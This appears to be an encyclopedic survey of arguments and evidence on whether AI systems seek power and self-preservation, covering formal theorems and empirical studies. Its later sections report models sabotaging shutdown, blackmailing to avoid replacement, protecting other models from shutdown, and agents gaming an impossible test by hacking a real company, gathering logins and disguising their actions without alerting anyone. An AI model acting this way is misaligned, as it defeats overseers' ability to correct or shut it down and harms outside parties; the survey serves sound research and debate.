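This seems to answer the charge of ambiguity, because skill at reaching goals could explain both why the agent looks beyond the game and why it keeps its goal. But the reply assumes that the agent has one clear goal to judge everything by. People don't seem to have one, and neither do language models as Heylighen describes them. An agent with many competing values might well change some of them on reflection, for better or worse. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do very great damage if people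 designed or used it badly.

### What moral convergence would require

Häggström says that moral truth would move an AI only if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Häggström is sceptical of them but doesn't rule them out, and he admits that his defence of fixed goals is partly circular, because it assumes that such goals can survive reflection.

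He credits Armstrong with suggesting that the truth might lie in between. Reflection might lead agents towards one of several possible goals, depending on where they started. If so, designers couldn't give an AI just any lasting goal, but they could try to start it close to a good one.

Armstrong wrote his defence of orthogonality for philosophers who assume that a clever enough AI would work out the right morality. He says the paper succeeds if it forces them to give positive arguments for that assumption. He also argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely wide range of goals, which is a stronger claim than that badly motivated superintelligences could exist.

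*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people have treated arguments about what is possible as if they showed that hostile AI is likely, and finds the same ambiguity in Armstrong's paper. But a single possible counterexample is enough to refute the claim that intelligence guarantees morality. On likelihood, Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, disputes Bostrom's view that making a superintelligence behave ethically would be especially difficult.

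Even a perfectly moral machine might have goals opposed to ours. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though it might not involve harming anyone. Häggström recalls an example that Bostrom gave in 2014. If the true morality were hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, a superintelligence that followed it would turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains would not be the best use of that matter. Bostrom suggested keeping the Milky Way for humans and other animals and using the other galaxies, about a hundred billion of them, to produce pleasure. But people could arrange this only if they could still choose the machine's values. If knowing the moral truth compelled the machine to act on it, it would have to convert the Milky Way too.

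## Whether most goals make power worth seeking

Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples that agents with almost any final goal would want to survive and gather resources. Counterexamples are easy to find, such as an agent that wants only to switch itself off and so has no use for survival. Other researchers have therefore tried to prove that most goals, rather than all, make power worth seeking, and philosophers have questioned what the proofs imply about real machines.

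### The two doors

Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors, choose a room behind it, and stay there for good. The first door leads to one room and the second leads to three. An observer knows this layout but not what the agent likes. If the values the agent places on the four rooms come independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes exact ties practically impossible, each room is equally likely to be its favourite. The favourite is therefore behind the second door three times in four, so the observer can predict the agent's choice of door fairly well from the layout alone.

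Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved theorems based on this kind of reasoning, using a standard model called a Markov decision process. In this model, an agent's actions move it between a finite number of states, such as rooms, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function gives each state a number. A reward *t* steps away is worth γᵗ times as much as the same reward now, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the highest possible total discounted reward.

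Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure the power of a state *s* by how well an agent starting there could do on average, across the reward functions it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in *s*, V\*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can get from *s* onwards, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction turns the total into an average per step, so a state doesn't count as more powerful just because the future is long.

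If rewards fall evenly between 0 and 1, the single room has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets whatever that room is worth. The hall has a power of 3/4, which is the average value of the best of three rooms. An agent that goes through the second door is therefore seeking power in this sense, even if it only wants to sit in a particular room.

### What "most" goals means

Nobody draws an AI system's goals from a known distribution, so Turner and colleagues wanted a result that does not depend on one. They start from any set of rewards and consider every way of shuffling them among the states. If the four rooms are worth 10, 6, 3 and 1 in some order, there are 24 possible orders. The 10 is in the single room in 6 of them, and in one of the three rooms off the hall in the other 18.

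In any order where the single room is the best, swapping its reward with that of the first room off the hall makes the second door the better choice. Different orders remain different after the swap, so at least as many orders favour the second door as favour the first. This holds for any four numbers. In the theorems, "most" reward functions favour one action over another if, whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many shuffles make that action better as make it worse.

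This way of counting gives every shuffle equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good ones.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking resources

The pairing works only if the options behind one door include a copy of the options behind the other, and few environments are that regular. Turner and colleagues prove a further theorem, with looser conditions, for an agent that cares only about its average reward over an endless future. This agent's choice depends only on the states where it could end up. Models usually represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. If there were 1,000 other states in which it could stay, shutdown would be the best choice in only one of every 1,001 shuffles.

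Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts kill the player. Death leads straight to a game-over screen, but a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other lasting states. Avoiding immediate death is therefore worthwhile under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

Keeping options open can also mean leaving things alone. A robot in a room with a vase, for example, would tend not to break it straight away, because it couldn't put the vase back together. Destroying a forest is irreversible too, so a preference for open options might sometimes protect living things. But clearing the forest could supply energy that opened up other options, and the theorems don't show which effect would be larger.

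Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it. They say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power would mean taking it from anyone else. Their theorems also cover only optimal behaviour in a finite world that the agent can fully observe. Trained systems are rarely optimal, though Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over.

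Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled resources more directly in a 2016 paper. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) describes their model as dividing the world into regions, among which the agent allocates resources. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and how the resources used at one step produce more at the next. In such a model, an agent that cares about only one region can still do better by bringing in resources from the others, provided that moving them uses up less than they yield. But this result depends on the model's rules, and Tarsney points out that such results give only limited support to a claim meant to hold in a wide range of situations.

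### Gallow's biases

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what anyone could predict about a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires. He distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take a lot of time and might fail. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that arguments for convergence need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

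Gallow proves that in a one-off choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either. But the agent with the two doors gets a second choice in the hall, so it compares the single room with the best of three.

When there are more than two acts, or more than one stage, Gallow finds three biases. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with many possible outcomes is an average of good ones and bad ones, so such an act is rarely the agent's favourite. The effect can be modest. In one of his examples, the agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent. This bias might make an agent less likely to pursue some of the goals on Bostrom's list. An agent that makes itself more intelligent can't easily predict what it will decide afterwards, so self-improvement may leave more to chance.

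In many simple cases, an agent with random desires is also more likely than not to prefer keeping them. Suppose an agent can keep its present desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that guarantees it will choose *a*. It may care about the change itself as well as what it gets, so there are three possible results: keeping its desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, or changing them and getting *a*. If the values of all three come from the same continuous distribution, the best result involves keeping its desires two times in three. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. This is compatible with Gallow's finding, since an agent might usually prefer to keep its goals even if giving them up wouldn't be irrational.

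The remaining bias Gallow finds is towards choices that allow more choices later. This bias can work against survival. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the round, it gets the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires would probably play.

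It isn't clear that any of these biases would lead an agent to get rid of people. People might threaten its future choices, but Gallow points out that a world with other deliberating agents may give it more decisions to make than an empty one. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either.

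### Useful, pursued, and pursued to the point of catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek power. The strongest is that they would seek so much power that succeeding would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the case for expecting a catastrophe depends on this last claim.

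Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate convergence with drivers in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on their book's website. Drivers have different destinations, but almost all sometimes have to stop for fuel. The comparison fits Thorstad's first two claims well. But drivers fill the tank and move on, and very few would hijack a fuel tanker even if they could get away with it. Thorstad similarly says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that a state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors, since it may give some weight to the welfare of the people in them.

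A machine might have no such scruples. The danger would then come from its lack of concern for people as well as from the usefulness of power, and the theorems don't show that machines will lack this concern.

Thorstad has three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorems to support the strongest claim. First, the theorems mainly concern avoiding shutdown. An agent might avoid shutdown to save whales, and power as the theorems define it would help it do that.

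His second objection is to counting states. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland had 100 states and the rest of the world had three, a favourite state picked at random would be in Dreamland about 97 percent of the time. By the logic of the theorems, most agents would go there and stay, and the problem would have an easy solution. But if any sensible agent would see that counting sheep in 100 ways is much like being switched off, that logic is wrong, and we can't infer much about what agents will do from the number of states.

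This seems a serious problem for predictions based on counting, because the number of states depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world. It is less of a problem for arguments that start from a particular goal. An agent that wanted to calculate the digits of pi would stay out of Dreamland however many kinds of sheep it contained, because it couldn't calculate there.

Finally, Thorstad argues that shuffled goals don't tell us much about an agent's actual goals. Suppose he values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives the goals of someone who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more shuffles that favour a crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Whether the same is true of an AI system depends on how its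 training works.

### When the desire for power predicts behaviour

Tarsney takes a position between the two sides. He responds to Gallow and to Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of the 2026 paper. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and he measures its power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes.

For example, suppose an agent can give any one of three possible outcomes a probability of 80 percent, leaving 10 percent for each of the others. With more money, it could raise that to 90 percent, leaving 5 percent for each of the others. The money would help it whichever outcome it preferred, unless it was indifferent among all three. Tarsney proves that when one position extends an agent's options in every direction like this, an agent with random goals is practically certain to choose it. If the position only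 adds some options without removing any, the agent is more likely to choose it than the alternative, but not certain to.

Gallow had warned that such results can be trivial. If power means being able to get what one wants without giving anything up, it is obviously useful, but so are birthday candles on the same terms. Tarsney replies that his results also have implications for cases where power requires some sacrifice, because an agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will accept at least a small loss or risk to reach it.

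But most real choices close off some options while opening others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and also predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof compares two positions that give an agent different kinds of control over four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get an equal chance of each of the other three. In the second, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/2, and the other three get 1/6 each. The table shows the expected utility of each position when the agent gives every outcome a value of either 0 or 1.

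| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the one that is hard to please wants the best chance of the one good outcome. Someone who doesn't know which kind of agent to expect can't predict which position it would choose.

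The prediction becomes firmer if an agent could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could serve its goals better, whether the agent is easy or hard to please. Nobody is likely to have power that complete, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Most agents would be tempted by it unless their prospects were already very good or they had to sacrifice a great deal to seek it. In a world with many powerful agents, like the present one, seeking power is risky and can rule out other good things, such as a quiet private life. Convergence might then be of little use in predicting what AI systems would do.

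One agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza would all go along with whatever toppings anyone suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the order. But when agents want different things and won't give way, an agent that seeks power will to some extent seek to take it from others.

### Whether trained goals resemble random ones

Turner, Gallow and Tarsney reason about unknown or random goals, but none shows that training produces anything like a random goal. Gallow grants the assumption for the sake of argument. Tarsney says that future agents might predictably have values that make them uninterested in power or make their power harmless.

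Training errors often seem to produce goals close to the intended one. Thorstad cites an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent also came to value the keys themselves, which had accompanied success during training, and when there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

This makes it harder to draw conclusions about trained systems from studying random goals, but it doesn't make trained goals safe. An agent that valued keys for their own sake and could plan years ahead would have a reason to buy metal and build a key factory. Systems with similar training may also make similar mistakes, whereas random errors would differ between systems.

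Thorstad thinks mistakes of this kind become rarer and less extreme as systems learn from a wider range of situations. He also points out that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't take over the world to promote green tea. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed that harm. Thorstad thinks language models understand morality too well to make such mistakes easily, and cites one model's answer that it wouldn't give everyone tumours to find a cancer cure faster. But a system can know what people would object to without caring about it, as Häggström's Go player does.

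Even if trained goals are nothing like random ones, the theorems help identify which features of a goal make power useful. Power is more useful to an agent that cares about the distant future than to one that cares only about its next step. It is also more useful to an agent that cares only about results than to one that objects to some ways of getting them. Companies that train agents to finish long projects may be encouraging them to care about the distant future, whatever the projects are.

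### Goals that are easy to satisfy

Some goals give an agent almost no reason to seek power. Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. If it stopped to improve its own mind, hoard resources or take any other precaution, the milk would arrive later. Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips is different, because it can keep checking its count without losing anything.

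Other goals might be easy for people to satisfy. Suppose an AI system wants only a high score on each task. Its developers could promise it one as long as they didn't catch it undermining them. If a guaranteed high score is worth 1 to the system and no score is worth 0, cooperating might be worth 0.99. An attempt to take control that would yield 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed would then make sense only if the chance of success were above 99 percent. If cooperating were worth only 0.4, a 41 percent chance would be enough.

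This arrangement would work best while people could still stop the system. A much more powerful system might trust its own ability to take control more than its developers' promises, and take over to guarantee its scores. It might also have a second, more ambitious goal that it kept hidden. Satisfying its goal of high scores would not address the hidden goal, and might give that goal more influence over what the system did.

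### Yudkowsky's case against easygoing machines

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky doubts that superintelligent machines would keep satisficing, or settling for a result that is good enough. He argues that a satisficing agent would be unstable because one way to get a good enough result is to build a successor that always wants more, just as even a very lazy person might be glad to have hard-working genies.

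This shows that a satisficing agent could build a relentless successor without going against its own goal, but not that it would, since an easier plan might also be good enough. Over enough decisions, though, an agent with no aversion to building such a successor might eventually build one, so a safe satisficer would probably also need that aversion.

Yudkowsky also argues that training may give a system many different goals, perhaps a hundred. Even if 99 were easy to satisfy, a little more energy might always help with the last. The system would then use whatever the other goals didn't need to pursue that one, which could be enough to make it want a Dyson swarm. He thinks training is likely to produce at least one unlimited goal, because such goals are simpler than goals with limits on space, time and effort. He gives no measurements to support this. Developers pay for computing time, so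 they have a reason to reward systems for finishing quickly and stopping, which could teach the systems some limits. A system's goals could also include a slight concern for living things, which would give it a reason not to cover the Earth in solar panels.

Yudkowsky's commercial argument is more straightforward. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want AI systems that can cure cancer, and training a system to succeed at hard tasks like this tends to make it persistent, as he and Soares also argue in their book. He compares such systems to Stockfish, a chess program that tries to keep every pawn. Someone could build a version that gave away a few pawns when it was sure to win, but that version wouldn't be any simpler.

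Useful systems seem likely to be tenacious, but a system can be tenacious at a task without having a goal that has no limits. Stockfish and other ordinary chess programs don't try to get a faster computer. A company might want an AI lawyer that argued every point of a contract and then stopped, but it wouldn't want one that bribed the judge. The distinction is harder to maintain for open-ended projects such as curing cancer, where more money, equipment and computing would nearly always help.

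Yudkowsky also argues that some AI systems could be ambitious even if most were easily satisfied. Some people stop working once they have earned a million dollars, but others go on to build huge companies. Likewise, if OpenAI stopped after building easily satisfied systems, a competitor could continue. If each of 100 superintelligent systems independently had a 99 percent chance of being easily satisfied, there would be only about a 37 percent chance that all of them were. However, one exception couldn't simply take what it wanted if the other 99 systems, or the people working with them, had reasons to stop it. It would be in the crowded world that Tarsney describes, where seeking power is risky, unless it got far enough ahead of the others to bring near-absolute power within reach.

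## What present AI systems show about their goals

The theorems about power do not show what goals training produces. Researchers have looked for evidence by asking language models what they prefer and by staging situations in which someone is about to switch a model off. Since July 2026, they have also been able to study a large group of AI agents that broke into another company's computers. Nearly all this evidence concerns language models and agents built on them, which Heylighen thinks have no drives of their own.

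### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' preferences fit together well enough to count as a system of values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed these in pairs to 23 models and told each model to answer only A or B. Because a model may favour whichever option comes first, they swapped the order and combined the answers.

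They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. If property rights for AIs had an average utility of 1 and the parrot 0, each with a spread of 1, the model would choose property rights about 76 percent of the time. A computer adjusts the numbers until the formula matches the answers as closely as possible.

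No set of utilities can represent preferences that go round in a loop, like those of Omohundro's traveller, so a good fit isn't guaranteed. Random choices would produce a loop in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1 percent. The utilities also predicted choices more accurately in more capable models.

Larger models also seemed to value some states as means to others. Mazeika and colleagues described 20 situations in which two starting points could each lead to a good or a bad ending, with different probabilities. The larger models' utilities for the starting points were closer to what one would expect if the models cared about the endings. This effect disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.

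These findings count against the idea that language models only repeat scattered opinions. They are weaker evidence that the models have goals they would work to achieve, since a film critic can rank 500 films consistently without wanting to make one. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. This test comes a little closer to action, but it still compares one kind of answer with another.

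### What the measured preferences favour

Mazeika and colleagues labelled the outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. Models of all sizes moderately favoured outcomes that gave them power without force. More capable models tended to disfavour power that depended on force, though a few didn't. Models also moderately preferred outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves multiplied.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models would accept new values by describing futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. The larger models were more averse to reversing their strong preferences, as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect of an agent that protects its goals. The researchers say this doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

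The models tend to prefer having influence and not having their values changed, which gives some support to people who expect conflict by default. Their dislike of force is evidence against that view. If the models acted on these preferences, the result would be closer to the gradual loss of human influence that Hendrycks predicts than to Soares's prediction that machines burn the biosphere for fuel.

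The best-known result concerns how GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, weighed AI against human welfare. For each kind of good, such as lives in a given country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve that gives the utility of *N* units:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The researchers could then calculate how many units of one good the model treated as equal to one unit of another. GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. The researchers measured wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, each roughly a year of life in good health, and found that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain humans.

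Ratios like these can look more extreme than the choices behind them. If two goods have the same *a*, one unit of the better good is worth e^(d/a) units of the other, where *d* is the difference between their values of *b*. A ratio of ten to one takes a difference of 4.6 when *a* is 2, but only 1.15 when *a* is 0.5. The questions were also written on the assumption that GPT-4o has a wellbeing to compare with a person's.

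### How the form of the question changes the answer

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) retested how GPT-4o compares the lives of people from the same 11 countries. With a four-point scale that forced it to favour one side, it again ranked some countries above others. With a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer in every comparison. They didn't repeat the comparison between AIs and humans, so their study doesn't show whether GPT-4o would also have been neutral between them.

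Researchers put 180 opinion-survey questions to five leading models, sometimes reversing the order of the possible answers or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between the 15 countries in the survey. In another experiment, models rated job applicants' cover letters, and some ratings changed considerably when the models were asked to give reasons first.

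GPT-4o's forced choices still suggest a preference between countries, because a completely indifferent model should have split them about evenly, and in both studies it didn't. The preference was weak enough to disappear when the model could also give a neutral answer, though training may have taught GPT-4o that neutrality is the acceptable answer. Which result matters more depends on how people use the system. A chatbot can decline to rank human lives, but a program that dispatches ambulances has to choose where to send each one.

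Khan and colleagues' findings are compatible with the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found, because a model can answer one kind of question consistently and another kind differently. Khan and colleagues conclude that the answers depend largely on how researchers ask, but they still see some value in such surveys. It would therefore be rash to treat GPT-4o's preference for its own wellbeing as a settled goal.

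### Whether models resist being switched off

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message told the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Palisade's researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even after being instructed to allow it. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that most of the results for twelve other models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

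Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a similar test to find out why models did this. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* reports the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. The model counted as complying only if it asked for the next problem straight away, so even pausing to save its answers was a failure.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied at once |
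|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the message appeared | 7% |
| A shutdown message might appear, and it should comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown came before every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

The researchers also tested the last three versions on o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, with 500 runs each. Neither model tried to avoid shutdown. The DeepMind team concluded that the original instructions had not made clear whether the models should finish the problems or accept the shutdown. A model that valued its own survival above following instructions should have resisted most when it faced deletion.

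A perfect score in 1,000 runs is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent, or up to about 3,000 failures in a million similar runs. The DeepMind team accepts that resistance might reappear with more runs or in a different setting. Palisade also tried clearer instructions, which didn't eliminate resistance, but the DeepMind team found Palisade's wording less effective than its own.

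In the discussion of *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, one reader objected that confusion over instructions is compatible with instrumental convergence, since the model avoided shutdown to finish a task, like Russell's coffee-fetching robot. One of the researchers replied that it matters whether the model takes its goal from the prompt or carries it from one situation to the next, because people can override a goal that comes from the prompt by adding a rule in plain language. The reader answered that an agent could be just as dangerous if it worked out in each new task that survival would help.

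The tests seem to support Omohundro's claim that an ordinary task can give a system a reason to stay on. They also seem to support Heylighen's view that these systems have no strong desire to survive apart from what people ask of them, because a clear instruction was enough to stop the resistance. But the instruction worked because the developers knew what to rule out. They would find it harder to write one for every harmful shortcut an agent might discover.

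### Threats of replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in more realistic surroundings: simulated companies where they could read sensitive information and send emails on their own. The models' assigned goals were harmless. In some runs the company planned to replace the model with an updated version, and in others the company's plans conflicted with the model's goal.

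According to Anthropic's summary in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, models from every developer harmed the company in at least some cases, including through blackmail and corporate espionage, when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The researchers closed off the harmless alternatives, so the results show what models might do under pressure, but not how often they would do it in ordinary work.

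In one version of the test, the blackmail is harder to explain as confusion over a task. Anthropic gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement would have the same aims and do the job better. Most still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so replacing them must be bad for it. Others distrusted the description of the new model, and some asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected that the behaviour came from a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning and distrust of the set-up. A later forum study, *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, found that models always accepted shutdown in simple scenarios without conflicting goals. That weakens the case for a general survival drive, but it doesn't explain the blackmail in Anthropic's more elaborate scenario.

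These results also fit Salib and Goldstein's argument that a system facing shutdown has a reason to strike first if it can't protect itself by other means. But Anthropic didn't test whether a model with legal rights would have bargained instead.

### Studies of continuation in 2026

If software cares more about its goals than about any one copy of itself, as Bostrom suggested, it should resist replacement less when its successor shares those goals. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern somewhat like this. When researchers described the new model as a fine-tuned version of the existing one (the same model with some extra training), the bias against upgrading fell by 8.7 percentage points. In models that reason at length before answering, it fell by 16.5 points. Calling the new model a competitor raised the bias by 5 points.

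This might mean that the models care about their goals continuing, but it could also come from human writing, in which people usually prefer to hand a business to their children rather than a rival. Reminding the models to be honest, helpful and harmless made no clear difference, and some bias remained even when the researchers ordered them to accept replacement. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* treats this as a sign that self-preservation is a robust objective that competes with instructions. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the full compliance in DeepMind's test, though judging a proposed upgrade is a different task from obeying a shutdown message.

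Models sometimes also protect each other. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz. In one, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a history of friendly dealings with another model and prevented its shutdown in 99.7 percent of trials. A Google DeepMind team had found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress the importance of achieving a goal. But the Berkeley researcher Dawn Song told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language.

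A model might protect another model because it learned loyalty from human stories, or because its training rewarded cooperation. It can't simply be keeping itself running to finish a task. Whatever the cause, this behavior would matter to people who rely on one AI system to supervise another.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In June 2025, Anthropic said it knew of no case of this kind of misalignment in real use, in a statement that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a practice program through one particular flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets.

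OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of what agents did and the reasoning they wrote as they worked. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a highly persistent research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

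The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible, and agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. Within hours they worked out the answers. But they believed the scoring system would check how they got them, so they tried to learn how the system worked and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, and the answers would have passed.

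METR used AI tools to label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
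| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The tools labeled about 60 agents as mainly wanting to understand or reach the scoring system, and about 30 as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' records. METR had no time to check the labels carefully. None of the labels concerned survival, which is only weak evidence that survival didn't matter to the agents.

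Their behaviour is more informative. Some agents volunteered for experiments likely to end their run or make them fail their task, so that others could learn from the result. One with a large remaining budget hesitated, but agreed after reasoning that its prospects might already be close to zero. Many volunteers thought they had already lost their chance of passing, so they had little to lose. Even so, an agent that valued continuing to run for its own sake would have had a reason to refuse. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain some of this behaviour.

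The incident gives stronger support to the prediction that agents seek resources. Two thirds of the sample showed an interest in infrastructure or login details, and agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. They collected access that might prove useful later, and in doing so harmed a company that had never agreed to take part.

Still, those resources were mostly a means to a passing score, so the behavior seems better described as excessive pursuit of a task than as a desire for power or survival. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that training for success makes systems persistent. The aim was also close to what training rewards, which fits Thorstad's view that trained goals are usually near misses, though this one still led to a serious break-in.

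The agents' knowledge of human values did little to stop them. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One concluded that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Another refused to join, and a third blocked a plan to email a researcher because it considered the email manipulative. But METR found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did. Only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none did. This counts against Heylighen's hope that values learned from human writing will keep harmful actions improbable, at least for familiar kinds of wrongdoing such as hacking.

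None of this shows how the agents would have weighed a passing score against human lives. METR did not investigate whether they would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

### Self-reports and tests that models recognise

Researchers often infer a model's motives from what it writes, but their prompts can suggest the answer. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) has a model choose between two actions twice, once with "superficial" thoughts for users to see and once with "true inner thoughts" that nobody will know. The paper counts the model as self-preserving if either choice protects its existence. But people have written many stories about machines with secret plans, and a model might write another simply because the prompt calls for a hidden self.

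The reasoning that agents write while they work is probably better evidence, especially if they don't expect anyone to score it. The Hugging Face agents tried to disguise their recorded actions but didn't seem interested in disguising their written reasoning. But METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the attackers, to read most of this reasoning, and found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying.

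Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In DeepMind's experiment, Gemini wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33 percent of the runs where it didn't comply at once. With an advance warning, there were fewer runs like this, but Gemini wondered about the message in 89 percent of them. Some of what looked like resistance may therefore have been an attempt to solve a puzzle. A model could also look safer than it is if it behaves well because it thinks someone is watching. The Hugging Face agents attacked a real company, although they knew that they were taking a test.

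### From present systems to more capable ones

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates three easily confused claims. The first, for which there is evidence, is that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations. The second is that some future systems will do so too without substantial intervention. The third is that they will resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. A test in which a model finishes a set of maths problems after a shutdown message gives little support to the third claim, because the test did not tell the model that anyone would be hurt.

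Mazeika and colleagues found that as models became more capable, they grew more attached to their present values but also more averse to gaining power by force. The first trend suggests more conflict as models improve and the second suggests less, so together they don't settle the question. Both findings also come from questionnaires given to models less capable than the latest ones.

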